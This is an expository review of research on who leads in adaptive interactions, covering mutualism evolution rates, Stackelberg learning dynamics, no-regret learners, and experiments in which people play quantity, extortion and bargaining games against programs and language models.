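One of the best-known mutualisms is between acacia trees and *Pseudomyrmex* ants. The ants live in the trees' hollow thorns and eat nectar and other food that the trees provide, and in return they attack animals that eat the trees (Rubin and Moreau 2014, *Genome-wide rates of molecular evolution are higher in mutualistic plant-nesting ants*). Rubin and Moreau later sequenced the genomes of three ant species that had independently come to depend on plants and four closely related species that had not (2016, *Comparative genomics reveals convergent rates of evolution in ant–plant mutualisms*). The plant-ants' genomes had evolved faster overall, and differences in population history did not seem to explain this.

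Lichen fungi show the opposite pattern. A lichen is a partnership between a fungus and algae or photosynthetic bacteria. In *Should we hail the Red King?*, Ametrano, Lumbsch and colleagues (2022) compared about 2,000 protein-coding genes in lichen fungi and related fungi that don't form lichens, using two groups in which lichens had evolved independently. The lichen fungi's median rate of DNA change was 19 per cent lower in one group and up to a third lower in the other. But between 13 and 26 per cent of the genes had changed faster in the lichen fungi, as had most of the ribosomal DNA, which the researchers examined separately. They think the slower pace probably comes from long generations, since lichens grow slowly, but they had no generation times for the species they studied.

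The ant results don't count against the Red King effect, or the lichen results for it, because both studies compare mutualists with their non-mutualist relatives, while the effect concerns a species and its partner. A plant-ant that evolves faster than other ants may still evolve more slowly than its tree. Ametrano and colleagues had no genome-wide rates for the lichens' photosynthetic partners. They mention one earlier study in which a lichen fungus had changed faster than its alga, but that study used ribosomal DNA, which often evolves at a different rate from the rest of the genome.

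Even if researchers knew both partners' rates, they would not know which kind of speed the rates reflected. The rate at which neutral mutations accumulate depends on mutation rate and generation time but, as Veller and colleagues point out, not on population size. Neutral rates therefore omit some of the factors that mattered most in their model, and two species with identical neutral rates could have very different prospects. Rates in protein-coding genes do reflect selection, but Ametrano and colleagues studied widely shared genes in which selection mostly removes changes. The genes that govern what the partners give each other may have evolved differently.

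Rates of molecular change can help show whether one partner evolves faster than the other, but they do not measure how much each partner gains, as Ametrano and colleagues say of their own results. To test directly whether the host leads, an experiment would have to vary how many generations the symbionts spend in one host and how easily they can move to another, and measure both partners' survival and reproduction.

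## What learning theory adds: a small step size is not enough

Selection can turn a slow host into a leader because it acts on hosts only after their symbionts have adapted to them. A person, firm or computer program that learns from experience may instead judge each change in its behavior before its partner has responded. If it does, it will not become a leader, however slowly it learns.

### What a learner measures

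In the quantity game, the first firm's profit is π1 = q1(12 − q1 − q2). Suppose each firm keeps adjusting its output in whichever direction would raise its profit if the other firm's output stayed the same. Then

dq1/dt = a(12 − 2q1 − q2)

dq2/dt = b(12 − 2q2 − q1)

where a and b are the firms' speeds. Both firms stop changing only when both brackets are zero, which happens at the Nash equilibrium, where each produces 4. The speeds affect the path the firms take and how long it takes them, but not where they end up.

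To do better, firm 1 has to wait until its rival has finished adjusting before it judges a change in its own output. Raising output from 4 to 5 raises profit only once the rival has cut back in response, so a firm that judges the change straight away returns to 4. A firm that waits stays at 5, moves on to 6, where it earns 18, and finds that 7 earns only 17.5.

The impatient firm is following the partial derivative of its profit,

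∂π1/∂q1 = 12 − 2q1 − q2,

which is the effect of a little extra output while the rival's output stays fixed. The patient firm is following the total derivative,

dπ1/dq1 = ∂π1/∂q1 + (∂π1/∂q2)(dq2/dq1),

which adds the effect of the rival's response, as in Day and McLeod's formula. Each extra unit from the rival costs firm 1 an amount q1, and the rival cuts its output by half a unit for each unit that firm 1 adds. The added term is therefore q1/2. At 4 and 4, the partial derivative is zero but the total derivative is 2, so the patient firm keeps expanding. Once the rival is giving its best response, the total derivative equals 6 − q1, so the firm stops at 6.

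A firm that already knew this formula could raise its output to 6 at any speed. Slowness helps a firm that doesn't know how its rival will respond, because it gives the firm time to find out. If the firm judges each change when its rival has completed only a fraction f of its adjustment, it gets part of the advantage and ends up producing 12/(3 − f), the same formula that applied to hosts with loosely tied partners. If both firms follow the total derivative, each expecting the other to cut output, they earn only 11.52 each.

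### Learning on two timescales

Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019), in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games*, designed a pair of learning rules that combine slowness with the total derivative. The follower takes steps along its partial derivative. The leader takes steps along its total derivative, and these steps become ever smaller relative to the follower's. This gives the follower time to settle, so the leader is approximately right to assume that it is facing a best response. The leader works out the slope of that response from the follower's payoffs:

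slope = −(∂²π2/∂q1∂q2) / (∂²π2/∂q2²)

In the quantity game, this is −(−1)/(−2), or −1/2.

Fiez and colleagues simulated a version of this game with a larger market, production costs and random noise. When both firms used partial derivatives, their outputs approached the Nash equilibrium of 30.67 and 33.67. When the first firm used the total derivative and took smaller steps than its rival, their outputs approached the Stackelberg equilibrium of 46 and 26. According to the game's formulas, this raises the first firm's profit from about 940 to 1,058 and cuts its rival's from about 1,133 to 676. The first firm's relative step size also changed between the two simulations, but the derivative accounts for the whole difference in outputs, because with partial derivatives the firms would have approached the Nash equilibrium at any pair of speeds.

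The method doesn't always find a Stackelberg equilibrium. Outside games of pure conflict, the learners may settle somewhere else or keep cycling. But Fiez and colleagues show that learners who start close enough to a stable Stackelberg equilibrium are likely to end up near it.

A leader that can experiment doesn't need to know the follower's payoffs. In *Nested Extremum Seeking Converges to Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026), both sides estimate slopes by making small oscillating changes to their own choices. The leader works so slowly that the follower has effectively settled before each of the leader's measurements, which therefore capture the total derivative.

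*Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the slower of two parts of a learning system the leader, but leaves the follower's response out of the leader's update. This may be a sensible way to train such a system. In the quantity game, however, a slow firm using this rule would end up at a quantity of 4.

The LOLA rule lies between these extremes because it accounts for only the partner's next step. Fiez and colleagues point out that it does not necessarily lead to a Nash or a Stackelberg equilibrium. If the rival's steps are a tenth of its partial derivative, one step is a fifth of its full response, and a firm using LOLA would produce about 4.3.

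### When the slower side becomes the leader

*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) gives the strongest theoretical support for the idea that the slower side leads. It models a decision-maker, such as a bank that predicts whether people will repay loans, and a population that changes its behaviour to get more favourable predictions. Earlier work assumed that the decision-maker leads, but here the decision-maker can choose to update more or less often than the population.

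Zrnic and colleagues divide time into epochs. In each epoch, the slower side updates once, and then the faster side updates τ times. If τ is large, the faster side has almost reached its best response by the end of the epoch. They prove that, under certain assumptions, play then approaches the Stackelberg equilibrium in which the slower side leads.

When the decision-maker is slower, it finds the leader's strategy by experiment. In each epoch, it deploys a model with a small random change, lets the population adapt, and uses the resulting loss to decide which way to adjust the model. A firm could do much the same in the quantity game. If it tries outputs of 3.9 and 4.1 and waits for its rival to adjust each time, it earns about 15.8 and 16.2, so it learns that it should expand. If it did not wait, both outputs would earn the same, and it could not tell which way to move.

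This result depends on several assumptions. Each side must have a single best response to whatever the other does. The decision-maker's loss after the population has adapted must be a convex function of its model, so that small improvements cannot leave it stuck at a point that is only locally best. The population must come close to its best response within each epoch, although a fixed epoch length can be enough if it adapts by a well-behaved gradient method and starts each epoch where it ended the last. Even then, progress may be slow, because the guaranteed upper bound on the average shortfall from the leader's best result shrinks with the fourth root of the number of epochs. Halving that bound takes 16 times as many epochs.

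When the population is slower, Zrnic and colleagues leave its learning method open but assume that its average result approaches that of the best fixed action, allowing for how the decision-maker would have responded to that action. This is much stronger than the usual assumption in learning theory, which takes the other side's actual moves as given. A slow firm producing 4 against a rival's 4 has no regret in the usual sense, because 4 is the best output against 4. By the stronger standard, its regret is 2 a round, because an output of 6 would have earned it 18 after the rival's response. So slowness gives the population a position it can exploit, but the theorem has to assume that it learns to do so.

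Their simulations don't separate the effect of slow updating from that of the learning method either, because the slower side always used the experimental method, which measures results after the faster side responds. The simulations ran for 50,000 epochs, with 100 or 200 fast updates in each.

Leading doesn't have to hurt the follower. Suppose a decision-maker predicts an outcome that equals a person's score on some test, plus noise. Scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. People want high predictions and can inflate their scores by up to 2 points. The decision-maker chooses how much weight to give the score.

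| | Inflation | Weight on the score | People's gain | Decision-maker's avoidable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision-maker leads | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Population leads | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

When the decision-maker leads, people inflate their scores as much as they can, so the decision-maker protects itself by giving the score little weight. If the population leads instead, it holds back, because more inflation would make the decision-maker trust the score less. Both sides prefer the population to lead. If people can inflate their scores by at most 1 point, it makes no difference who leads.

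But the model treats the population as a single player. Once the weight is 0.5, anyone who inflates by 2 points instead of 1 gains 1 instead of 0.5, and one person in a large population barely affects the weight. People would therefore have to act together, as ride-hailing drivers do when they log off at the same time to raise fares.

### Holding out against a no-regret learner

These results assume that the fast side comes close to a best response before the slow side moves again. A weaker assumption is that the partner is a no-regret learner, whose average payoff ends up no worse than that of the best fixed action in hindsight. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much an "optimizer", an opponent who knows the partner learns this way, can earn.

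They found that the optimizer can always earn an average arbitrarily close to its Stackelberg value, which is what it would earn as a leader facing a perfect best-responder, by playing the leader's strategy in every round. Suppose the optimizer demands 6 in every round of the division game. The learner's best fixed demand in hindsight is 4, which earns 4 a round, while any higher demand earns nothing. If the learner's total regret is R, it can have demanded more than 4 in at most R/4 rounds. For a no-regret learner, R grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the learner ends up demanding 4 or less in almost every round.

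The general proof works the same way. If the learner has several equally good responses, the optimizer changes its strategy slightly so that the response it wants becomes strictly the best. Every other response then gives the learner a lower payoff, so it can't choose them often. This requires that none of the learner's actions is always matched or beaten by some combination of the others.

The optimizer never moves, so the result concerns commitment rather than slowness. *Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (Brown, Schneider and Vodrahalli, 2023) considers no-swap-regret learners, which meet a stricter standard. Such a learner could not have gained by replacing a particular action with another in every round where it used that action. The paper shows that two of these learners are both content to keep learning only if both can earn their full Stackelberg values at once. In the division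 game, that would require 6 for each party out of a total of 10. At least one of them would therefore gain by switching to a permanent demand of 6, although both would get nothing if both switched.

### Earning more than a leader

Deng and colleagues also identified three cases in which the optimizer can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run. In the first, the game is one of pure conflict, so the learner's guarantee limits its losses and therefore the optimizer's gains. In the second, the learner has no swap regret, which means that each action it uses must be nearly a best response to the optimizer's average behaviour in the rounds where it uses that action. The optimizer could get the same result by committing to that average behaviour, so it earns no more than a leader would. In the third, the learner has only two actions. Replacing one with the other wherever it occurs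 is the same as playing the other throughout, so an ordinary no-regret learner also has no swap regret.

With three actions, the optimizer can sometimes do much better. Many standard algorithms are mean-based, which means that they rarely use an action whose total payoff so far is well below another's. Deng and colleagues use a game like this one, with the optimizer choosing the row and its payoff first:

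| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.01 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

A leader can't earn more than 0 here. If it plays Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Middle, and the leader gets −2. If it plays Bottom less often, no response by the learner gives the leader a positive average payoff.

Suppose the optimizer plays Top for 500 rounds and then Bottom for 500, against a learner that always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. After the first half, the totals are 5 for Left, −500 for Middle and 0 for Right. Left's total falls below zero after a few rounds of Bottom, and the learner moves to Right. Middle is the best response to Bottom, but its total doesn't get back to zero until the end of the second half, so the learner stays with Right. The optimizer therefore earns 2 in almost every round of the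 second half, for an overall average of nearly 1.

The learner has no regret in the usual sense, because no fixed action would have earned it more than about zero. But it would have earned more by playing Middle whenever it played Right. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a no-swap-regret learner would avoid this problem, because it would evaluate Right only over the rounds in which it played Right and would soon switch to Middle.

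Slowness hurts the learner in this example. The learner gives old and new rounds equal weight, so it responds more and more slowly, and the optimizer profits by changing course once. But learning faster does not fully protect the learner. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) describes a game in which the learner keeps shifting towards whichever action would have earned a higher payoff in the latest round. The optimizer switches whenever the learner has settled on a single action, which keeps the learner constantly adjusting and earns the optimizer 1/2 per round, compared with a Stackelberg value of 1/3.

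Brown and colleagues calculate the most that an optimizer could earn against any no-regret learner in a given game. They show that some no-regret learner concedes this much, but they have to construct that learner specially. In some games, mean-based learners concede no more than the Stackelberg value.

### Finding the right strategy

An optimizer that knows both sides' payoffs can compute the leader's strategy efficiently. Brown and colleagues asked how long an optimizer that knows only its own payoffs would take to find that strategy through play. This optimizer would have to try various strategies and see how the learner responds to each, which takes longer if the learner has a long memory.

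Suppose the learner's record reflects a new strategy only after a trial as long as all previous play combined. Twenty trials would then take about a million rounds, compared with about 2,000 against a learner that effectively forgets everything older than 100 rounds. Brown and colleagues prove that in some games, the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of actions against a mean-based learner, but only polynomially against a no-swap-regret learner. These games include safe actions that protect the learner against several of the optimizer's moves and give the optimizer a payoff of zero. A mean-based learner leaves these actions only when a single move dominates its entire history. An unyielding party may therefore know that it could lead such a partner but never find out how.

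Earning more than the Stackelberg value can be hard even with complete information. *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves that no efficient algorithm can always plan a nearly optimal sequence of moves against a mean-based learner, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. "Nearly optimal" means within a certain fixed loss per round. Earlier work had proved this for one popular learning algorithm and for optimizers that choose a single action each round. The new result covers a broad class of mean-based learners and allows the optimizer to randomise.

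The proof turns a known hard problem into a game. The problem is to find a large set of points in a network with no two directly connected. In the game, the optimizer can "activate" a point, making a particular action attractive to the learner, and then "harvest" it, earning money as long as the learner keeps choosing that action. But if the optimizer activates two connected points, another of the learner's actions becomes more attractive, and the earnings stop. A profitable plan therefore reveals a large set of unconnected points, so an efficient planner could solve the original problem.

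This result concerns the hardest games, and a particular game may be as easy to exploit as the one with Top and Bottom. In games of pure conflict, the optimizer can do well by simply playing its best response to the learner's current mix of actions in every round. Its total payoff then falls short of the best possible plan's by no more than the learner's regret.

### Several learners at once

Deng and colleagues' guarantee can fail when the optimizer faces two learners who also affect each other. *Playing Against No-Regret Players* (D'Andrea, 2022) gives an example in which one learner chooses Top or Bottom and the other chooses Left or Right. Each learner earns 1 from Top-Left or Bottom-Right and nothing otherwise. The optimizer has only one action, and earns 1 from Bottom-Right but nothing from Top-Left. If the learners start at Top-Left, neither gains by switching alone, so they stay there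 and the optimizer earns nothing. When the optimizer holds its action fixed, a single learner settles on its best response, but two learners still play a game with each other, and that game may have several equilibria.

The optimizer can do even worse than in the least favourable of those equilibria. In another example, the optimizer earns 0 from Top-Left or Bottom-Right, 1 from Top-Right and −1 from Bottom-Left. Every Nash equilibrium between the learners gives it an average of 0, but D'Andrea constructs two no-regret learners who cycle through Top-Left, Bottom-Right and Bottom-Left, which gives it an average of −1/3. This cycle is a correlated equilibrium, meaning that neither learner could gain by replacing one of its actions with the other. D'Andrea proves that, against learners who meet a standard similar to no swap regret, the optimizer can still guarantee roughly what it would earn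 if they always settled on the correlated equilibrium that is worst for it.

### Partners who look ahead

None of these learners tries to influence what the optimizer will do later. A customer, for example, might refuse to buy today in the hope of a lower price tomorrow. If buyer and seller are equally patient, a seller who doesn't know what the buyer is willing to pay can't do better by adjusting its price over time than by offering the best fixed price in every round.

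Albert, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* that pricing is unusual in this respect. In randomly generated games, the probability that a leader can profit from learning about a forward-looking follower approaches one as the number of possible follower types grows. But their leader can commit in advance to how it will use what it learns, which a party that is only slow to adapt cannot do.

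## What happens when people face machines that adjust

In theory, a slow learner leads only if it judges each change in its behaviour after its partner has responded. People might do this without meaning to, because they react more slowly than computers. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) tested this in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* by having people play a game against a program that adapted at different speeds.

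### Changing the machine's speed

Each participant moved a cursor left or right to choose a number h between −1 and 1, while the program chose a number m. A bar on the screen showed the participant's current cost, and the instructions were to keep the bar as small as possible. Participants never saw m. Their cost was

½h² + (7/30)m² − (1/3)hm + (2/15)h − (22/75)m + 12/125

and the program's cost was ½m² + h² − hm, which makes m = h its best response. At each step, the program moved a fraction α of the way from its current m towards h. The researchers used seven values of α, from 0, where the program stayed at −0.2, to 1, where it copied h at once. Twenty people each played two 40-second trials at each speed, in random order. One of the two trials swapped left and right, so that participants couldn't memorise good positions.

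The formulas give these costs at four possible outcomes, the last two of which matter in later experiments:

| Outcome | h | m | Participant's cost | Program's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Stackelberg equilibrium, participant leading | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Each side correctly anticipates the other's response | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
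| Program's optimum | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

When the program didn't move (α = 0), people's choices were close to the Nash equilibrium and differed significantly only from the Stackelberg equilibrium. As the program got faster, their choices shifted towards the Stackelberg equilibrium, and at α = 1 they differed significantly only from the Nash equilibrium. So the participants did better when they were the slower side.

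Someone who moves the cursor and then looks at the bar sees the effect of the move plus as much of the program's response as has happened by then. If the program has completed a fraction f of its response, a person who keeps moving in whichever direction shrinks the bar will settle at

h = (11f − 5)/(25 + 5f).

This gives −0.2 when f = 0 and 0.2 when f = 1, just as a firm's output in the quantity game rises from 4 to 6. If the program took 60 steps a second, the rate at which the experiment recorded data, it needed about 4 seconds to close half the gap to h when α was 0.003 and about a tenth of a second when α was 0.1. Participants could easily judge a move before the slower program finished responding, but could hardly do so before the faster one finished. People who followed the partial derivative of their cost would have ended at the Nash equilibrium with either program.

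The experiment gives the program no comparable chance to lead. At α = 0 it is fully committed to −0.2, its Nash action. If it had stayed at −0.08, the participant's best response would have been −0.16, and the program's cost would have been 0.016 instead of 0.020. The program also loses nothing by following, since its cost is the same at both equilibria, whereas the follower in the quantity game loses almost half its profit. Participants received a flat $2 regardless of how they did. The result is good evidence that people can find a leader's strategy by trial and error, but it doesn't show how they would behave if they lost a lot by following.

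### Showing people their costs with the machine held still

*Scientific Reports* published a version of this study in 2025. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (Isa, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a follow-up with more participants. It comes from the same university and includes all three original researchers, so it is not an independent replication. It used five adaptation speeds, 30 people per condition, and games in which each side chose one or two numbers. When participants saw only their current cost, shown by the size of a circle, the earlier pattern reappeared. Their typical choices were near the Nash equilibrium at α = 0.001, about halfway between the Nash and Stackelberg equilibria at α = 0.01, and near the Stackelberg equilibrium at α = 0.1.

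Another 30 people saw a grid of 49 dots around their cursor. The shade of each dot showed what their cost would be at that position if the program's action didn't change. This display shifted people's choices back towards the Nash equilibrium, although faster programs still moved them towards the Stackelberg equilibrium. At the middle speed, people's costs rose instead of falling.

The surrounding dots show the partial derivative, because they leave out the program's response, while the dot under the cursor shows the cost after any response the program has already made. If people lead because they judge their moves after the program has responded, information that leaves out the response should weaken their lead, and it apparently did. If they led because they had worked out the structure of the game, there would be no obvious reason for the extra information to hurt them. Isa and colleagues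 suggest that people rely on the surrounding dots when the program is slow, because a move then has roughly the effect the dots show. When the program is fast, the colours change unexpectedly as the cursor moves, so people may pay more attention to the colour under the cursor.

The researchers also simulated a participant who tries a point on either side of the current position, lets the program take ten steps after each, and moves towards whichever point gave the better result. The participant ended near the Nash equilibrium when the program adjusted slowly and near the Stackelberg equilibrium when it adjusted quickly, using the same rule in both cases.

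However, the two displays differed in sampling rate as well as in the information they gave. The circle version recorded 60 samples a second and the grid version recorded 24. If the program took one step per sample, as the published algorithm suggests, it adjusted two and a half times more slowly in the grid version at the same α. At α = 0.01, it would have taken 2.9 seconds instead of 1.2 to close half the gap. A slower program moves people towards the Nash equilibrium with either display, so some of the display's apparent effect at the middle speeds may come from the program's speed.

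### When the machine adjusts its rule

In their other two experiments, each with 20 new participants, Chasnov and colleagues let the program change how it responded to people. The program applied a linear rule, such as m = Lh, instantly but revised the rule only after every two 20-second trials.

In the second experiment, the program estimated how people responded to changes in m, then adopted the rule that would be best if they kept responding that way. People adapted to the new rule, the program made a new estimate, and so on for ten rounds. Play moved from the Stackelberg equilibrium towards the outcome in which each side correctly anticipates the other's response. If play had reached that outcome, the program's cost would have more than doubled, so learning how people responded did not help the program. The change favoured the participants, and was statistically significant in the slope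 of the program's rule but not in the actions themselves.

In the third experiment, the program tried two slightly different slopes, measured its own cost under each, and adjusted the slope in the direction of lower cost, without estimating people's responses. By the end, its costs were not significantly different from zero, the lowest possible.

The participant's cost formula shows how this works. If m = Lh, the part of the cost that is proportional to h is

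(2/15 − 22L/75)h.

At the initial slope of 1, this term is negative for positive h, so the participant gains by increasing h, up to 0.2. At L = 5/11 the term disappears and any move away from zero increases the participant's cost. The best choice is then h = 0, which makes m = 0 and gives the program its ideal outcome. Participants were still choosing their best action under the rule, but their cost was about 0.096 instead of 0.080.

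In this experiment, the program acted as fast as possible but changed its rule slowly, judging each rule after people had adapted to it. It resembles the hosts in Frean and Abraham's model, which respond to each symbiont immediately but evolve their way of responding slowly. So it matters whether the slow party is slow to change its actions or slow to change its rule. People lead when a program only reacts to them, but they follow when it experiments with how it reacts. People also had a lower cost under the program's final rule than the 0.144 they would have had at the Nash equilibrium.

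### Teaching a program to give way

People also lead when they have to choose a quantity in each round and can think about it for as long as they like. Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008), in *Rage Against the Machines*, had more than 600 people play a 40-round version of the quantity game against one of five programs. The price was 109 minus total output, and each unit cost 1 to produce. At the Nash equilibrium, each side produces 36 and earns 1,296 a round. A leader produces 54 and earns 1,458, while its follower produces 27 and earns 729. The participants knew that their opponent was a program with a fixed algorithm, but not which algorithm. Most of them played online for a place on a high-score table, and another 50 played in a laboratory for money. In the laboratory, average outputs were:

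| Program's rule | People | Program |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the person's last output | 48.7 | 29.3 |
| Best response to all the person's past outputs | 41.3 | 33.8 |
| Trial and error | 38.5 | 35.0 |
| Repeating outputs that have earned more | 42.8 | 37.6 |
| Copying whichever side earned more last round | 40.3 | 45.4 |

People had the largest lead over the program that chose its best response to their last output. The second program chose its best response to the whole history of play, so someone who raised output had to wait longer for it to reduce its own. This fits the idea that the leader's advantage depends on how quickly the follower responds.

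Players who outproduced the program did not always earn more than they would have at the Nash equilibrium. On average, first-time players earned slightly less than the Nash profit against each of the first three programs. People who played again earned more than the Nash profit against the first two. Against the program that responded to their last output, 19 per cent of first-time players and 32 per cent of repeat players produced at least 50 in almost every round. One of the most successful players produced 55 every time.

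Another player did better than a leader would by repeatedly producing about 108, 70, 54 and 42. The first quantity drives the price to zero and the player loses 108, but the program responds by producing nothing in the next round. The player then earns 2,660, 1,890 and 1,638 as the program resumes production. The average is 1,520 a round, compared with 1,458 for a leader and 1,522 for the best possible cycle.

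Producing a lot failed against the program that copied the more profitable side. As long as the price is above cost, whichever side produces more earns more, so the program copies large outputs instead of cutting its own. If the person produces 54, the program does too, and both earn nothing. First-time players earned less than half as much against this program as against the first three. Some repeaters tried starting with low outputs, but the program does not copy a smaller output that earns less than its own. A slow player gains no advantage from a partner's speed if the partner's fast reply is not a best response.

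People played less aggressively when their pay depended on their profits. Laboratory participants paid this way produced 42.3 on average, while others who received a fixed €10 produced 47.7. Raising output usually costs money until the program responds, which may have discouraged people who were playing for profit.

### Leading another person

Economists call this strategic teaching, which means giving up some profit now to change how an opponent behaves later. It seems to be less common when both players are human. Dürsch and colleagues compared their results with an earlier experiment in which people played a similar quantity game against each other. Those players produced about 9 per cent less than the Nash quantity, whereas people facing programs produced 33 per cent more, or 17 per cent more in the laboratory. People may consider leading unfair, fear retaliation or expect another person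 to be more stubborn than a program. The earlier experiment was shorter and used a slightly different price formula, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

Continuous games between two people also tend to end at the Nash equilibrium. In *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions*, Braun, Ortega and Wolpert (2009) turned the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game into movement tasks in which players also tried to minimise effort. Pairs mostly reached Nash outcomes, while individuals who played both sides, one with each hand, found cooperative ones. People adapt more slowly than computers, so neither player in a pair can usually assume the other has finished responding.

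Some people do make others give way, but not by being slow. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), participants with more power over their partners quickly began to exploit them. They got their partners to cooperate while cooperating less themselves, and earned substantially more than players in the same position who did not exploit their partners.

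### Programs that do not yield

In all these experiments with programs, the person could lead and the program could adjust. The roles reverse when the program never changes its strategy and the person has to decide whether to accept the smaller share.

In *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) paired 60 students with programs for 60 rounds. In each round, the players received 3 points each if both cooperated and 1 each if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 5 and the cooperator nothing. The most extortionate program cooperated 69 per cent of the time after both had cooperated, and 54 per cent of the time after only the student had. It never cooperated in the first round or after the student had defected.

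These probabilities keep the program's long-run gain over mutual defection at three times the student's. A student who always cooperates gets 1.91 points a round, and the program gets 3.73. If the student always defects, both get 1. Cooperating is therefore the student's best response, even though three quarters of the combined gain goes to the program. Other programs were mildly extortionate or generous. The generous ones also rewarded cooperation, but never earned more than their partner in the long run.

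The extortionate programs earned more than the students they played, as the theory predicts. But they earned less than the generous programs, because students cooperated with them only 34 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for the generous ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortionate programs never cooperated, compared with only one of the 30 facing generous ones. Against the most extortionate program, a student who cooperated 10 per cent less often lost about 1.1 cents a round, and the program lost about 2.9 cents.

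Students did not know they were playing against programs, and 60 rounds may have been too few to learn how to respond to a partner that acted partly at random. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) varied both factors in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, using the same strongly extortionate and strongly generous strategies. They assigned 256 students to play 60 or 500 rounds and told half of them that their opponent was a computer.

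When students knew this and played 500 rounds, extortion earned 2.94 points a round and generosity 2.26. Cooperation with the extortionate program rose from 56 per cent in the first 100 rounds to 76 per cent in the last 100. In the last 60 rounds, the program averaged 3.13 points, more than it would have received from constant mutual cooperation. When students knew this but played only 60 rounds, the two strategies earned about the same. When they did not know, generosity earned more than extortion at both lengths, and the gap was larger in the longer game.

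Time alone therefore did not make people accommodate. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are less likely to demand fairness from a machine and may also see less point in trying to teach it. Milinski, in *Extortion a prosocial strategy*, compares these refusals to rejecting an unfair offer in an ultimatum game, where one person proposes a division and both get nothing if the other rejects it. A refusal has no future benefit in a single encounter, but in a repeated game it may persuade the other side to behave better. Refusing therefore makes sense against a person who might change, but not against a fixed program. The experiment can't separate the effects of caring less about fairness and seeing less point in teaching, because telling people they faced a computer could affect both.

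An extortioner can also have a reason to tolerate refusals. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) reports that extortion between human volunteers persisted when whoever finished ahead received a bonus. Refusing to cooperate lowers both players' earnings but may not put the refuser ahead, so the extortioner can still collect the bonus.

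The ranking of extortion and generosity depended on the number of rounds, so a short game can be a poor guide to a longer relationship. Even a 500-round game leaves out much of what gives people bargaining power elsewhere. Participants could not find another partner, organise with others who faced the same program, or change the payoffs. They also had little to lose. At 1.1 cents a round, cooperating 10 per cent less often would cost a student about 66 cents over the shorter experiment, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would hold out if their wages or housing were at stake. The experimenters also chose the payoffs, so nobody had to discover what the other side wanted, and nobody could pretend to want something else.

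### Bargaining with language models

Language models can talk as well as choose actions, which makes them less artificial partners. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students negotiated with agents based on GPT-5. Both sides had private payoffs and up to six rounds of messages to reach a deal. Students got about 40 per cent of the gains from trade in 89 negotiations over the price of a property, and about 54 per cent in 55 negotiations over a job offer, which involved several issues. They had been trained in negotiating over several issues just before the job exercise, which may have helped them. In the property exercise, the student was always the seller, so the lower share could reflect the role as well as the model's skill. Neither result isolates the effect of adjusting slowly, and six rounds leave little time for one side to learn that the other won't move.

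Language models don't necessarily bargain stubbornly. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compared 216 people with two 2024 models in a game where groups of three traded coloured chips. The models made more generous offers, which other models usually accepted, while people rejected each other's offers more often. But people and models played in separate groups, so the experiment doesn't show whether people would have exploited the models' generosity.

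People may also adjust to a machine because of what they expect it to do. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 experiment by Barak and Costa-Gomes that used the beauty contest. In this game, each player picks a number, and whoever is closest to a set fraction of the average wins. If that fraction is less than one, reasoning about what others will pick pushes the numbers down towards the Nash equilibrium. The same people chose significantly lower numbers against language models than against other people. Someone who expects a machine to be unlikely to change its position might likewise concede before testing whether it would.

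*Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) is the closest counterpart to the extortion experiments. In this study, 234 people played a series of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, most of them with GPT-5.2 and the rest with another person. After each round, a game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing. People cooperated with the model in 49 per cent of rounds when they could not communicate with it. A single chat before each game raised this to 84 per cent, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point more.

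The model made no extortionate demands. Its play most resembled tit-for-tat. It usually opened by cooperating and rarely defected first, but it punished defection for longer than people did. When chat was available in every round, tit-for-tat was the most common strategy against another person, used by an estimated 40 per cent of participants. Against the model, Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of tit-for-tat, and the most common strategy was unconditional cooperation. They warn that unconditional and conditional cooperation are hard to tell apart when almost everyone is cooperating. But when defection did occur, participants who had threatened to punish it did so only about half the time, so a less cooperative model might have been able to take advantage of them.

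## When following is better than leading

A program that never gives way can take the larger share from people because their best response is to give way. In other games, the best response to a party that doesn't adjust is to exploit it, or to gain more from its restraint than it does. Slowness can also backfire in the division and quantity games, for instance when the partner is slow too.

### Opposed interests

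In the coin game, the player who wins by mismatching is at a disadvantage if it can turn its coin only once every ten rounds while its opponent can do so after every round. It wins the round in which it turns its coin, but its opponent then copies it and wins the next nine. The slow player could have won half the time, instead of a tenth, by tossing its coin before every round.

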